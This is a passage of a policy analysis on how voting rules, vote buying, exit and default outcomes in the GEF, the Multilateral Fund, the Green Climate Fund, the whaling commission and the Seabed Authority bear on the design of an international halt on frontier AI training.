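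China could have asked for a formal vote, which would normally have delayed the programme until December. It had little chance of winning, because more than 70 other Participants would have had to withhold their votes and its own contributions were far too small to block approval. Its decision to settle for a footnote fits the idea of bargaining in the shadow of a vote, in which an objector who expects to lose accepts a smaller concession.

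Another possible explanation is simpler: the chairs treated one objection as compatible with consensus, as they did with the American ones, and no member challenged them. If so, the outcome depended on the members' habits and had little to do with the 60 percent thresholds. Under any explanation, the Council's decision fits its own rules awkwardly, because the Council had no consensus in the WTO's strict sense and held no vote. The decision is consistent with those rules only if a member can oppose a proposal without blocking consensus.

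A lone objector has more power when a decision is proposed by mail than at a meeting, provided that the objector notices the proposal and replies in time. If the chief executive had proposed the programme by mail, China's objection alone would have postponed it to the next meeting. In 2009 some members complained that the secretariat was sending too many important decisions by mail, without proper discussion.

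Members have other ways to object without blocking a decision. In December 2025, some asked for further review of particular projects because they were worried about security and the handling of money in the host countries. IISD's *70th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025) reports that the Council approved the work programme of 30 projects and programmes, and that the secretariat promised the extra reviews. The secretariat also agreed to include members' statements and footnotes in the programme's documents.

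An older decision is harder to explain by either the voting rule or a universal veto. In the 2000s the GEF introduced the Resource Allocation Framework, a formula for dividing money among recipient countries. Many members disliked it, and Pérez del Castillo heard it described as something a minority of the Council had pushed through without proper deliberation. If every member had a veto, any opponent could have stopped the formula. The opponents may even have had enough Participants to vote it down, if that description was accurate. They more likely let it pass because donors controlled future contributions.

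### The cost guidelines for HFCs

In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). They asked the Executive Committee to develop guidelines within two years on how much the Multilateral Fund should pay, including limits on what it would spend for each kilogram that a country gave up. The committee missed the deadline, and in 2023 it was still settling parts of the guidelines.

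Low limits save donors money, while high limits help recipients pay for new equipment, so the two sides of the dispute largely matched the two groups in the voting rule. In a vote, four members of either group could have defeated any limit they disliked. Members would have been stuck with or without a vote, so the delay is not evidence that the rule influenced the talks. Parity voting gave each group a reason to keep negotiating, but neither group could use it to end the talks.

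A vote could have settled the limit if one group had split. Six recipients and four of the smaller donors would have been enough to set a generous limit against the wishes of the United States and Japan. That possibility should have made the largest donors more willing to compromise, but the threat was probably not very credible because those donors would still have provided most of the money.

The committee could also put off a decision, because it kept approving preparatory work and individual HFC projects while it argued about the general rules. Members would have been under more pressure to compromise, or to vote, if nothing could have gone ahead without an agreement.

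### What members and staff think of the Council

Members' opinions of the GEF's Council indicate whether deciding by consensus leaves people feeling ignored, but not why members give way. Of the members Pérez del Castillo interviewed in 2009, 69 percent thought the Council made decisions transparently, 67 percent saw a high level of trust among its members, and 61 percent thought the system could reconcile countries' different interests and political views.

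Other answers were less favourable. Only 46 percent thought the GEF allocated money by well-defined criteria, which he put down partly to dislike of the allocation formula. Among Council members from recipient countries, 58 percent said the official summaries adequately covered the views they had expressed, which is probably about ten people, since there are at most 18 such members. When nobody votes, these summaries may be the only official record that a government disagreed but reluctantly gave way. Rules revised in 2024 also require the GEF secretariat to publish highlights of the discussions and recordings of the meetings.

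A later survey by the fund's own evaluation office (GEF IEO) had a similar overall result. In *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018), the office reported that 73 percent of respondents said the GEF was effectively governed. The survey had 123 respondents, a participation rate of 32.6 percent, and the office also interviewed 87 people. It presented its findings to the Council in November 2017.

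The 73 percent does not measure what governments think, because about two-thirds of the people invited did not reply, and those invited included GEF staff and the agencies that carry out its projects, as well as Council members, national officials, scientists and civil society groups. The evaluators found continuing concerns about representation, efficiency, accountability and transparency. They concluded that the Instrument and the rules of procedure did not fully reflect how the partnership worked. The rules certainly do not fully reflect how the Council handles objections.

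### No contested vote on national security

Neither fund has used its voting rule to settle a dispute over national security. The argument about Bhutan comes closest, since it touched on a disputed border. But the programme did not require China to start or stop doing anything, and China could oppose it in a footnote and keep its territorial claim.

A footnote would do little for a state that opposed lifting an AI halt, because it would not stop rivals from training more capable models. Such a state would have good reason to insist on a formal vote if it expected to win, and to deny that the search for consensus was over if it expected to lose. Members might then apply the thresholds for the first time in the dispute where the result mattered most, without an earlier vote as evidence that the losing side would accept the result.

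Someone would also need to decide when to stop looking for consensus, and the GEF's rules are vague about this. The law of the sea conference required two-thirds of its members to agree that consensus had failed. If an AI halt used the same method, just over a third of the members could keep the halt in place by preventing a vote, even if they would have lost it.

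## Power outside the vote: withholding money, leaving and paying for consent

A government that expects to lose a vote can still put pressure on the others by withholding its next contribution until they accept its terms, or by leaving. A rich government can also pay others to vote with it. Neither fund's voting rule prevents any of this, so equal vetoes may give their holders very different amounts of power.

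### The talks before the Council meets

GEF donors decide how much to give in the same talks where they discuss what the money should pay for. In Pérez del Castillo's 2009 evaluation, 74 percent of interviewees thought these replenishment talks largely shaped the objectives and priorities that the Council later adopted. Most donors and recipients considered this inevitable. Donors would not give large sums without some control over their use, and recipients did not want to openly challenge the governments that paid for their projects. The 74 percent figure measures opinion, so it can't show how different the GEF's priorities would have been if recipients had helped set them.

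In June 2009 the Council agreed to let four representatives of recipient countries and two of civil society take part in future talks. The ninth replenishment had five seats for recipient countries that do not donate, but the GEF lists those five as observers. Countries that both donate and receive money can attend as contributors.

The talks for the ninth replenishment ran from February 2025 to April 2026. The schedule in GEF (2025) listed the policy and programming directions "for decision" at the January 2026 meeting, more than four months before the Council considered them. On 31 May the Council received a single package containing the programming directions, the allocation of money, the policy recommendations and the draft resolution for the World Bank. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Council members generally welcomed it, although several were disappointed that there was less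 money than before. They then endorsed the whole package.

Donors told Pérez del Castillo that the Council does not rubber-stamp what they have negotiated. It can refuse, since recipient countries far outnumber the 75 Participants needed to block the package. But if the Council rejects a replenishment package, the fund is by default left with little new money, which hurts recipients much more than donors. Recipients also can't easily reject one priority they dislike without risking the rest of the package. Their veto is therefore much more useful against a single bad project than against a four-year programme.

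### The Resource Allocation Framework

The dispute over the Resource Allocation Framework shows the effect of this imbalance. Before 2006, the GEF set no amount for each country, and governments and agencies proposed projects that competed for the available money. The framework replaced this with a formula for biodiversity and climate projects. A country's score depended on how much its projects could benefit the global environment and on its performance, including its record with earlier GEF projects and the quality of its policies and institutions. Countries with high scores received individual allocations, while the others shared a pool.

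In the talks on the third replenishment, which ended in 2002, the donors proposed that the GEF allocate money by environmental priorities and national performance. The United States was the strongest supporter. It had also offered the GEF $70 million on top of its $430 million pledge if the GEF met performance targets. Many recipients objected to the formula, partly because some of its scores came from World Bank ratings of their governments. Small countries also had reason to worry that most of the money would go to a few large ones.

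The Council adopted the framework by consensus at a special meeting that ended on 1 September 2005. By then, donors were negotiating the fourth replenishment, so recipients that kept refusing would have put the next four years of funding at risk.

Recipient countries agreed to the formula, but the United States still pledged less money. It pledged $320 million to the fourth replenishment, about a quarter less than its basic pledge to the third. It might have pledged even less without the formula, but recipients had accepted a lasting change with no guarantee of the money. The GEF replaced the framework with a revised formula in 2010 and still allocates much of its money to countries by formula.

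### American money and the ninth replenishment

Donors' new contributions to the eighth replenishment were $4.64 billion, according to GEF (2025). If the initial $3.9 billion for the ninth consists entirely of new pledges, it was about 16 percent lower. Comparing it with the eighth round's total of $5.3 billion would then overstate the fall, because that total included about $690 million in money carried over from earlier rounds, investment income and repayments.

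Later pledges closed most of the gap. The total was close to $4.4 billion by 26 October 2026, after pledges from Spain and Uzbekistan, according to GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. GEF reports that Denmark and South Korea brought it to more than $4.5 billion in November. That is about 3 percent less than donors gave in the eighth round.

It is unclear whether any of this money is American. Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025) shows that the Trump administration's budget for the 2026 fiscal year proposed ending contributions to the GEF. A US Treasury official still attended the replenishment talks that autumn. She told the other members that the United States did not want to pay more for climate projects and would rather focus on biodiversity, plastics, illegal fishing and marine life beyond national waters. An anonymous source quoted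 in Devex's *Scoop* called the chance of further American contributions "positive but not certain".

Congress kept about $150 million for the GEF in the 2026 budget. Clarence Edwards of the climate research group E3G told Climate Home News (2026) that the money survived because of pressure from Congress and a shift towards topics other than climate. But the administration then requested no GEF money for fiscal year 2027 and proposed cancelling $150.2 million that Congress had already provided. The U.S. Treasury's *International Programs Congressional Budget Justification FY 2027* criticizes GEF projects as not benefiting American taxpayers, including $20 million for recycling in China. Even if the United States has made a pledge to the ninth round, the administration has not requested money to begin paying it.

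The United States was also behind on earlier pledges. In October 2025 it owed $88.0 million from the second replenishment, which ended in 2002, and $150.2 million from the eighth. These debts made up 99 percent of all arrears to the GEF. The debt from the eighth replenishment equals one of the four annual instalments of the $600.8 million the United States pledged.

These arrears have little effect on the United States' weight in a formal vote. If a donor's weight counts only what it has paid, the missing $238 million reduces the US share by about one percentage point.

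The US government can treat an institution very differently when missing a payment would reduce its votes there. In its budget document, the Treasury argues that the United States must meet its commitments to international financial institutions because doing so "preserves and protects U.S. voting power". In a development bank, a member that does not buy its share of new capital loses voting weight to those that do. For institutions that do not respond enough to American priorities, the Treasury proposes "exerting U.S. leadership by cancelling unspent funds". Because the GEF counts past contributions when it weights votes, a donor that withholds money in this way loses little voting power.

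Withholding money has less effect if other donors make up the difference. Donors other than the United States provided about $4.04 billion in the eighth round. If the November total contains no American money, they have increased their contributions by about 11 percent, and recipients had less reason to give way to American demands than it seemed from the first figures. But recipients could not have known that in January, when donors were settling the programme.

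Donors can also move their money elsewhere. *International Environmental Financing* (2013), a Congressional Research Service report for American lawmakers, states that the GEF's future depended on donor countries, which could strengthen it or replace it with other funds. Recipients can't do the same, because they can't create a new fund without donors.

### Leaving the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund's board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing countries. In July 2019, nine months after the United States blocked China's loan request there, the board agreed on a way to vote when consensus fails. A proposal needs four-fifths of the members present and voting, and it fails if four or more members of either group vote against it.

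If all 24 members vote in the Green Climate Fund, a proposal needs 20 votes in favour. Any five members can therefore block it, as can four from the same group. The same numbers can block a proposal in the Multilateral Fund's committee, but that committee has only 14 members, so four members are more than half of a group there, compared with a third in the Green Climate Fund.

This strong protection did not keep the United States in the Green Climate Fund. It had pledged $3 billion in 2014 and another $3 billion in 2023, but had paid only $2 billion when the Trump administration cancelled the rest in early 2025. On 8 January 2026 the United States left the fund and gave up its board seat. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026) linked the decision to the US withdrawal from the UN climate convention and said the fund's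 goals conflicted with affordable, reliable energy.

The announcement did not mention voting. The United States would probably have left even with a veto of its own, because its government opposed the fund's purpose. Congress still kept money for the GEF within a month of the withdrawal. The GEF gives large donors more weight, but its work on biodiversity and the oceans more likely explains the difference.

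The Green Climate Fund (2026) replied that the developed countries would choose a replacement and that the vacancy did not affect its operations. It already had the money for every project it had approved. Equal seats simplified the departure, because the developed-country group kept its 12 votes and nobody had to recalculate voting weights. The fund still lost any future American contributions. Filling the seat would help even less in an AI halt, because a departing resource holder could start training again.

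### When an outvoted member complies

In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli modelled an organisation whose members can defy its votes. They assumed that no court or police force can make a sovereign state comply, whereas most models of voting assume that everyone carries out the result. The members meet repeatedly to decide on joint actions, and a member that loses a vote must choose whether to take part anyway. Refusing spares it an action it voted against, but may end the cooperation from which it hopes to gain later.

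An example shows why this affects the choice of voting rule. Five states vote on a series of proposals. Each state is equally likely to gain or lose $4 million from a proposal, whatever happens to the others. If a state refuses to carry out a decision, cooperation ends for good.

| Votes needed to pass | Average gain per state from each proposal | Future proposals a losing state must care about to comply |
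|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | $0.75 million | 6 |
| 4 of 5 | $0.5 million | 8 |
| 5 of 5 | $0.125 million | None, because nobody loses |

Simple majority rule produces the largest average gain, $0.75 million per proposal, because it passes every proposal that benefits more states than it harms. But a state that has just lost a vote must accept a cost of $4 million, so complying is worthwhile only if it expects roughly six more proposals. A state that cares only about the next three or four will refuse.

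Raising the threshold to four votes makes this worse. The one state that is outvoted still faces a cost of $4 million, but the organisation now passes fewer useful proposals, so the state has less reason to stay. Only unanimity removes the problem, because no state has to carry out a decision it opposed, but here it gives up five-sixths of the gain from majority rule.

Maggi and Morelli reach the same result in their basic model. If members care enough about the future, they should use the majority rule that would be best with perfect enforcement, and otherwise they should require unanimity. A threshold in between is never best. This may explain why unanimity is so common among international organisations.

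A single high-stakes decision can have the same effect as impatience. Suppose one proposal would cost a state $40 million instead of $4 million. Under majority rule, the state would then comply only if it cared about more than 50 further proposals. An organisation can therefore work well for years on routine votes and then break down over one that a member considers vital. One remedy is to use majority votes for ordinary business and require unanimity for vital matters. The GEF similarly allows formal votes on projects but requires consensus to amend its Instrument.

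The basic model assumes that members are alike, but GEF members differ. A large donor can do without the fund more easily than a poor recipient can, so it has less to lose by refusing. Some decisions also take effect without the losing side's cooperation. A donor that loses a vote on a project cannot take back money it has already paid, and can withhold money only when its next payment or pledge is due. This explains why pressure builds around replenishments instead of Council votes.

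Unanimity works so well in the model because each state can act independently if a proposal fails. States in an AI halt would stay bound by it if a proposal to lift it failed, so they would need a reason to comply with the continuing halt as well as with decisions that pass.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

Governments can also win votes by offering money. The best-known evidence comes from the UN Security Council, which has five permanent members and ten temporary ones. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of at least four temporary members.

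In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker examined whether temporary members of the council receive more aid. A temporary member serves for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately, so its vote gains value and then loses it on a known date. Using data from 1946 to 2001, they compared the aid each country received while on the council with what it received in other years, allowing for changes in aid to all countries.

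American aid to a country rose by 59 percent when it joined the UN Security Council, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8 percent. For a typical developing country, this meant about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In important years, which Kuziemko and Werker identified by counting how often *The New York Times* mentioned the Security Council, the typical increases were $45 million and $8 million.

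The timing makes this evidence fairly strong, because aid rose around a country's election and fell soon after its term ended. A country that was becoming friendlier to the United States, or poorer, would not usually change back on the same schedule. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, over which the United States has traditionally had a lot of influence.

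Kuziemko and Werker measured aid but did not show that it changed particular votes. Some of the money may have gone to governments that already planned to vote with the United States, or to countries whose diplomats used their new access to ask for help. The increase in important years suggests that the vote itself had value, but it does not show whether the aid was a bribe or a reward.

The clearest single case is the United States' punishment of Yemen. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to remove Iraq from Kuwait. An American diplomat reportedly called it the most expensive no vote Yemen would ever cast, and the United States soon cut off about $70 million in aid. The resolution passed anyway, so the cut was more useful as a warning to other countries.

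Later research mostly supports the link between holding a seat and receiving outside money, though not for every kind of money. In *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied World Bank lending to 157 countries between 1970 and 2004. They found that temporary members received more projects but not larger loans.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the money does any good. In *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith compared countries elected to the council with similar countries that were not on it. The members' economies shrank by 3.5 percent relative to the others over the two years of membership and the two years after it. The members also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the effects were strongest in countries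 that were not already democracies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suspected that aid helped rulers stay in power without serving their citizens. Omar Bashir and Darren Lim argued in *Misplaced Blame* (2013) that the evidence did not show aid to be the cause. Their argument does not affect Kuziemko and Werker's finding about the size of aid.

### Compensation or a bought vote

Payment for consent can be legitimate. Developing countries accepted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in a bargain that created the Multilateral Fund, and few people would say donors bribed them. The payments covered costs the treaty imposed. Article 5 parties could claim them on the same terms, and everyone could see what they were for.

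Payments to individual voters can secure a group's consent without compensating all its members. Suppose a committee deciding whether to lift an AI halt includes seven non-frontier states, and lifting needs a majority of them. Each of the seven expects lifting the halt to cost it $100 million. The resource holders would have to pay $700 million to compensate all seven, but they need only four votes, which they can buy for slightly more than $400 million. The other three states then lose $100 million each and receive nothing, even though their group has formally agreed.

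Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that a buyer may need to pay much less than this if it offers more for a vote that decides the result. Suppose the resource holders promise each of the seven states $110 million for a decisive yes vote and $1 million for a yes vote that doesn't change the result. A state whose vote would decide the result gains $10 million by voting yes, after its $100 million loss, and a state whose vote would make no difference gains $1 million. Each state is therefore better off voting yes, whatever it expects the others to do.

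If all seven accept, the motion passes with three more votes than it needs, so no single vote is decisive. The resource holders pay $7 million in total for a decision that costs the group $700 million.

Real governments would probably be harder to buy than those in the example, because they can talk to each other and agree to refuse, they care about their reputations, and they might doubt that the buyer would pay. But the example shows why buying a group veto can cost much less than the harm the veto is supposed to prevent. Each state that sells its vote gets the whole payment for it, while the harm from the decision falls on every state in the group.

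Secret ballots would make such deals harder, because a buyer could not check how a state had voted. They would also stop citizens from finding out how their own government had voted. The GEF's public roll call lets both buyers and citizens see each state's vote.

A better protection would be to require equal terms for the whole group. Resource holders who offered money in return for lifting the halt would have to offer the same amount to all seven non-frontier states and pay each one regardless of how it voted. Dal Bó's scheme would then fail, because payments could no longer reward individual votes. To win over four states that each expect to lose $100 million, the resource holders would have to offer every member at least that much. The total would be at least $700 million, in line with the harm to the group.

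This works less well if the states expect different losses. The four with the least to lose could accept a payment that is far too small for the other three. A rule could tie payments to each state's loss, as the Multilateral Fund does when it pays the extra cost of particular projects. But while the fund can estimate the cost of converting a factory, nobody could reliably price the risk that a frontier AI model causes a catastrophe. A payment to a government also might not help the people who would bear that risk.

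A non-frontier state can have good reason to accept money for its consent. A poor country might reasonably think that the danger has become small and that cheap access to AI systems, or money for hospitals, would do its people more good than a longer halt. A ban on bargaining would stop it from using its veto to get what it needs most. The objection to paying for consent is much stronger when a government agrees to lift a halt that it still thinks is necessary, because its neighbours also have to live with the result.

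An agreement on equal terms would also be hard to enforce. A resource holder could reward a state's vote with a trade deal, military aid or a supply of chips without officially linking the two. Some of the extra aid that Kuziemko and Werker found went through UNICEF, where few people would have suspected it was payment for a vote on war.

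## When the default is a ban: who gains from a double majority

A government that buys votes or threatens to leave is usually trying to break a deadlock, and how urgently it needs to do so depends on what happens in the meantime. A double majority lets each side block a change but not make one alone, so it favours the side that can accept the default outcome, as the five-state example showed.

### Who benefits from a failed vote

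| Proposal that needs a majority on both sides | Result if the sides disagree | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money from a fund | The money stays in the fund | Those who would rather not spend it |
| Lift a ban that has no end date | The ban continues | Those who want the ban |
| Renew a ban that is about to expire | The ban ends | Those who want to resume the activity |

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the general result in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group that must agree before anything can change. Adding a veto player never makes change easier and often makes it harder, especially if that player's aims are far from everyone else's. Additional vetoes therefore protect the status quo, whether it is cautious or reckless. When governments write a ban into a treaty, they choose the future status quo by deciding whether the ban expires.

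Suppose a technical panel publishes a yearly estimate of the chance that resuming frontier AI training would cause a catastrophe. The estimate is 4 percent when an AI halt begins and falls by half a percentage point a year. A majority of the resource holders would support resuming once the estimate reaches 2 percent, and a majority of the non-frontier states once it reaches 0.5 percent.

If the halt has no end date and lifting it needs both majorities, it ends in year 7, when the non-frontier states are satisfied. If it lapses every year unless both majorities renew it, it ends in year 4, when the resource holders refuse to renew it. If the estimate reached 1 percent and stayed there, the open-ended halt would never end, while the renewable one would still end in year 4.

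A third group with its own veto would change neither date if it were willing to resume at 1 percent. Tsebelis calls this absorption, meaning that a new veto player has no effect if its position lies between those of the existing ones. Extra vetoes for scientists or regional blocs would therefore affect an AI halt only if their holders were more cautious than the non-frontier states or, under a renewable halt, more eager to resume than the resource holders.

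Non-frontier states may turn out to be the less cautious side. A resource holder that had a frightening accident in one of its own laboratories might want a longer halt than poor countries waiting for cheap AI systems. The open-ended halt would then protect the resource holder.

### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling is the closest thing to a long experiment with an open-ended ban. Each member of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has one vote, and the commission's binding rules are in its Schedule. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, while a non-binding resolution takes a simple majority, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). This is a single count rather than a double majority, but as long as neither the whaling camp nor its opponents have three-quarters of the votes, a change to the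 Schedule needs support from both.

In 1982 the opponents did have three-quarters, and they passed the moratorium by 25 votes to 7, one more than they needed, with five abstentions. It set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It also required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits, but the zero limits would not lapse if members failed to agree on new ones. The zero limits stayed in place because members did not agree.

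The Commission's scientists had meanwhile done much of what the review required. They developed a method for calculating how many whales could be caught without depleting their populations, and their chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the Commission would not adopt it. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but never agreed on the inspection rules meant to accompany it. Opponents of whaling had little reason to hurry, because the ban remained in force while there was no agreement.

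Some governments oppose commercial whaling even where it would not endanger a species, so better science could not have won their votes. Similarly, even if a technical panel reported that AI developers had met the agreed safety conditions, a group that preferred the halt for other reasons could prolong it by disputing how inspectors would monitor the new training runs.

### Attempts to lift it

Pro-whaling countries briefly won a majority in June 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. The declaration was only a resolution, and the Australian senator Rachel Siewert pointed out in Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling* that lifting the ban would have taken 53 votes.

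In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and let a simple majority pass some changes to the Schedule. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Three months later, Japan announced that it would leave.

Since then, supporters of whaling have mostly avoided votes. Antigua and Barbuda withdrew a proposal to overturn the moratorium in September 2024 and promised to return to it in 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* reports. At the same meeting, members voted 37 to 12 for a European Union resolution backing the moratorium. Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it, and Iceland abstained, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

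Antigua and Barbuda returned to the subject in Hobart in 2026, when the moratorium was 40 years old. Kessler's (2026) *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* describes a draft on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. Its backers gave up on the last day. The campaign group OceanCare reports in *IWC70* that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to stop the Commission from adopting its budget.

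The same threshold has stopped the moratorium's supporters from going further. Since the late 1990s, Brazil and its allies have wanted a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which would need a change to the Schedule. The table gives the results of three votes. The 2018 result is from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the 2024 result from The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*, and the 2026 result from Correio do Brasil's *Fracassa proposta para criação de santuário de baleias no Atlântico Sul* (2026).

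| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes for and against | Votes short of three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | 9 |
| 2024 | 40 | 14 | 3 | 74% | 1 |
| 2026 | 39 | 18 | 2 | 68% | 4 |

Greenpeace pointed out that some supporters missed the 2026 vote. Astro Awani's *Cadangan wujudkan santuari paus Atlantik Selatan sekali lagi terhalang* names Finland and Luxembourg among them. Their votes would not have been enough. Four more votes would have secured the sanctuary only if they had come from opponents changing sides. With all 18 still opposed, it needed 54 votes in favour, 15 more than it received.

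So each camp can protect the part of the status quo it likes. The whaling camp can't reopen the hunt, and its opponents can't add a sanctuary, even in waters where, as the animal welfare group IFAW complained, the whaling countries do not hunt.

### Recruiting members

Any government can join the Commission, so both supporters and opponents of whaling have looked for new members. The opponents did so first. Membership more than doubled in the few years before 1982, as campaigners and sympathetic governments encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join.

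Japan later found allies among African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, many of which received Japanese fisheries aid. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official of Japan's fisheries agency, told Australian television that Japan had to use diplomacy and development aid to win support. Cambodia, Ivory Coast and Senegal were among the sponsors of a 2024 draft on whaling and food security, whom Humane Society International describes as close allies of Japan. But that group campaigns against whaling, and a poor coastal state may have its own reasons to defend the use of marine animals for food. The anti-whaling side also gained European countries, including landlocked ones such as Luxembourg.

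Recruiting new members helps the defenders of a ban more than its opponents. In 2006, 33 members supported Japan's position and 32 opposed it. To reach a three-quarters majority without converting any of those 32, the whaling camp would have needed 96 votes, or 63 new members. Each new member that joined the other side would have raised both figures by three.

A simple majority within a group gives much weaker protection, because each new supporter of lifting a ban cancels out one opponent. If seven non-frontier states in an AI halt were split four to three against lifting it, two new members in favour would create a five-to-four majority for lifting. A resource holder could find two such states far more easily than Japan could have found 63. One precaution would be to make new members wait several years before voting on lifting the halt.

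### Objecting, leaving and hunting anyway

Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a change in the Schedule within 90 days is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland did not object in 1982. It left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

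Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It kept killing hundreds of whales in the Antarctic and the North Pacific under the convention's exception for scientific research, then left the convention in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters, as Digital Journal reports. By leaving, Japan lost its vote, and it stopped hunting in the Antarctic because only members can use the research exception.

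The three countries reported catching 825 whales in the year before the 2024 meeting, according to ThePrint. Around 1980, whalers were killing well over 10,000 a year. So the moratorium has achieved most of its purpose, even though it has never stopped the states most determined to hunt.

Iceland may now stop commercial whaling for reasons unrelated to votes in the Commission. Williams (2026) reports in *Iceland towards ban on whaling* that the government will introduce a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027. For 2026, it still authorised whalers to kill 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales, and by September they had killed 80 fin whales. *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (All Things Nordic, 2026) notes that if parliament passes the bill, only Norway and Japan will still hunt whales commercially.

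The right to object probably kept Norway inside the Commission, where it still reports its catches. An AI halt could not safely include such a right, because a single state that kept training frontier models could cause the harm the halt was meant to prevent.

### The chambers of the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters, uses a form of double majority with more than two groups. Its default depends on the kind of decision. Its rules come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a 1994 agreement that rewrote much of the mining section to satisfy industrial countries. Where the two conflict, the 1994 agreement prevails (NUS Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, 1994).

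The Authority's Council has 36 members. Four are among the largest consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four are among the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and four are among the main exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Each group of four is a chamber. Another six seats go to developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states, and 18 are shared out by region. The developing countries in those 24 seats make up a fourth chamber, while the developed countries in them belong to none.

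If members of the Seabed Authority can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three importers, three investors or three exporters can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. The Multilateral Fund requires a majority of each group in favour, so an even split in a chamber of four would defeat a proposal under the fund's rule but doesn't block one in the Seabed Authority.

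For a mining plan, the burden falls instead on those who want to reject it. A committee of experts, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines each plan and can recommend it by a simple majority. According to the agreement's text on ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the Council must then approve the plan unless two-thirds of its voting members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan takes effect, normally after 60 days.

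| Decision | What the Council needs | Result of deadlock | Fewest members that can cause deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter of substance | Two-thirds, with no chamber's majority opposed | No decision | 3, all in one chamber of four |
| Rejecting a plan the experts recommend | Two-thirds, with a majority in every chamber | The plan goes ahead | 2, both in one chamber of four |
| Adopting the rules for commercial mining | Consensus | No rules | 1 |

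These figures assume that every member votes. Two of the four investor countries can thus push a recommended plan through against the other 34 members. The negotiators wanted to assure companies that politics would not block an investment after experts had cleared it. They therefore required a large overall majority and the agreement of every chamber to reject such a plan, a rule that at first seems to protect everyone.

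The same trick would work in an AI halt. A clause might provide that the halt ends when a technical panel certifies that training is safe, unless a majority of each group votes to keep it. Although this clause would contain a double majority, the resource holders could end the halt by themselves after certification by withholding their majority. The non-frontier states' only real protection would be their influence over who sat on the panel.

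### Mining without the Authority

The International Seabed Authority has spent more than a decade negotiating the rules for commercial mining, which need consensus in the Council. A clause in the 1994 agreement, meant to prevent endless delay, lets a country that sponsors a mining company ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council fails, it must still consider the company's application. Nauru used the clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two years ran out in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. In July 2025, the foreword to the Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) still listed adopting them as part of the Authority's unfinished task.

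By then The Metals Company had turned to the United States, which has never joined the convention. A 1980 American law lets the government license mining in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up such licences, and the company applied within days.

In June 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found a second company's application to be in substantial compliance with the law, according to *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026). NOAA also certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September because NOAA had not let the public review the relevant studies, as the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump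 Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and its commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026).

*A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) presents the American licences as a way around the UN's protections. Members of the convention must not recognise mining rights granted outside the Authority, which could make the metals harder to process or sell in their territory. But they have no vote on what NOAA does.

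The Authority's voting rules do not fully explain this. The company complained about the missing rules, but the American government also wanted a supply of minerals that did not depend on China, and it had stayed outside the convention for four decades. The 1994 agreement had reserved a Council seat for the United States among the four importers, where it could have blocked a decision with the support of two of the other three. That offer did not persuade the Senate to ratify the convention, and the United States had the ships, the money and the licensing law to stay out.

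### Expiry dates

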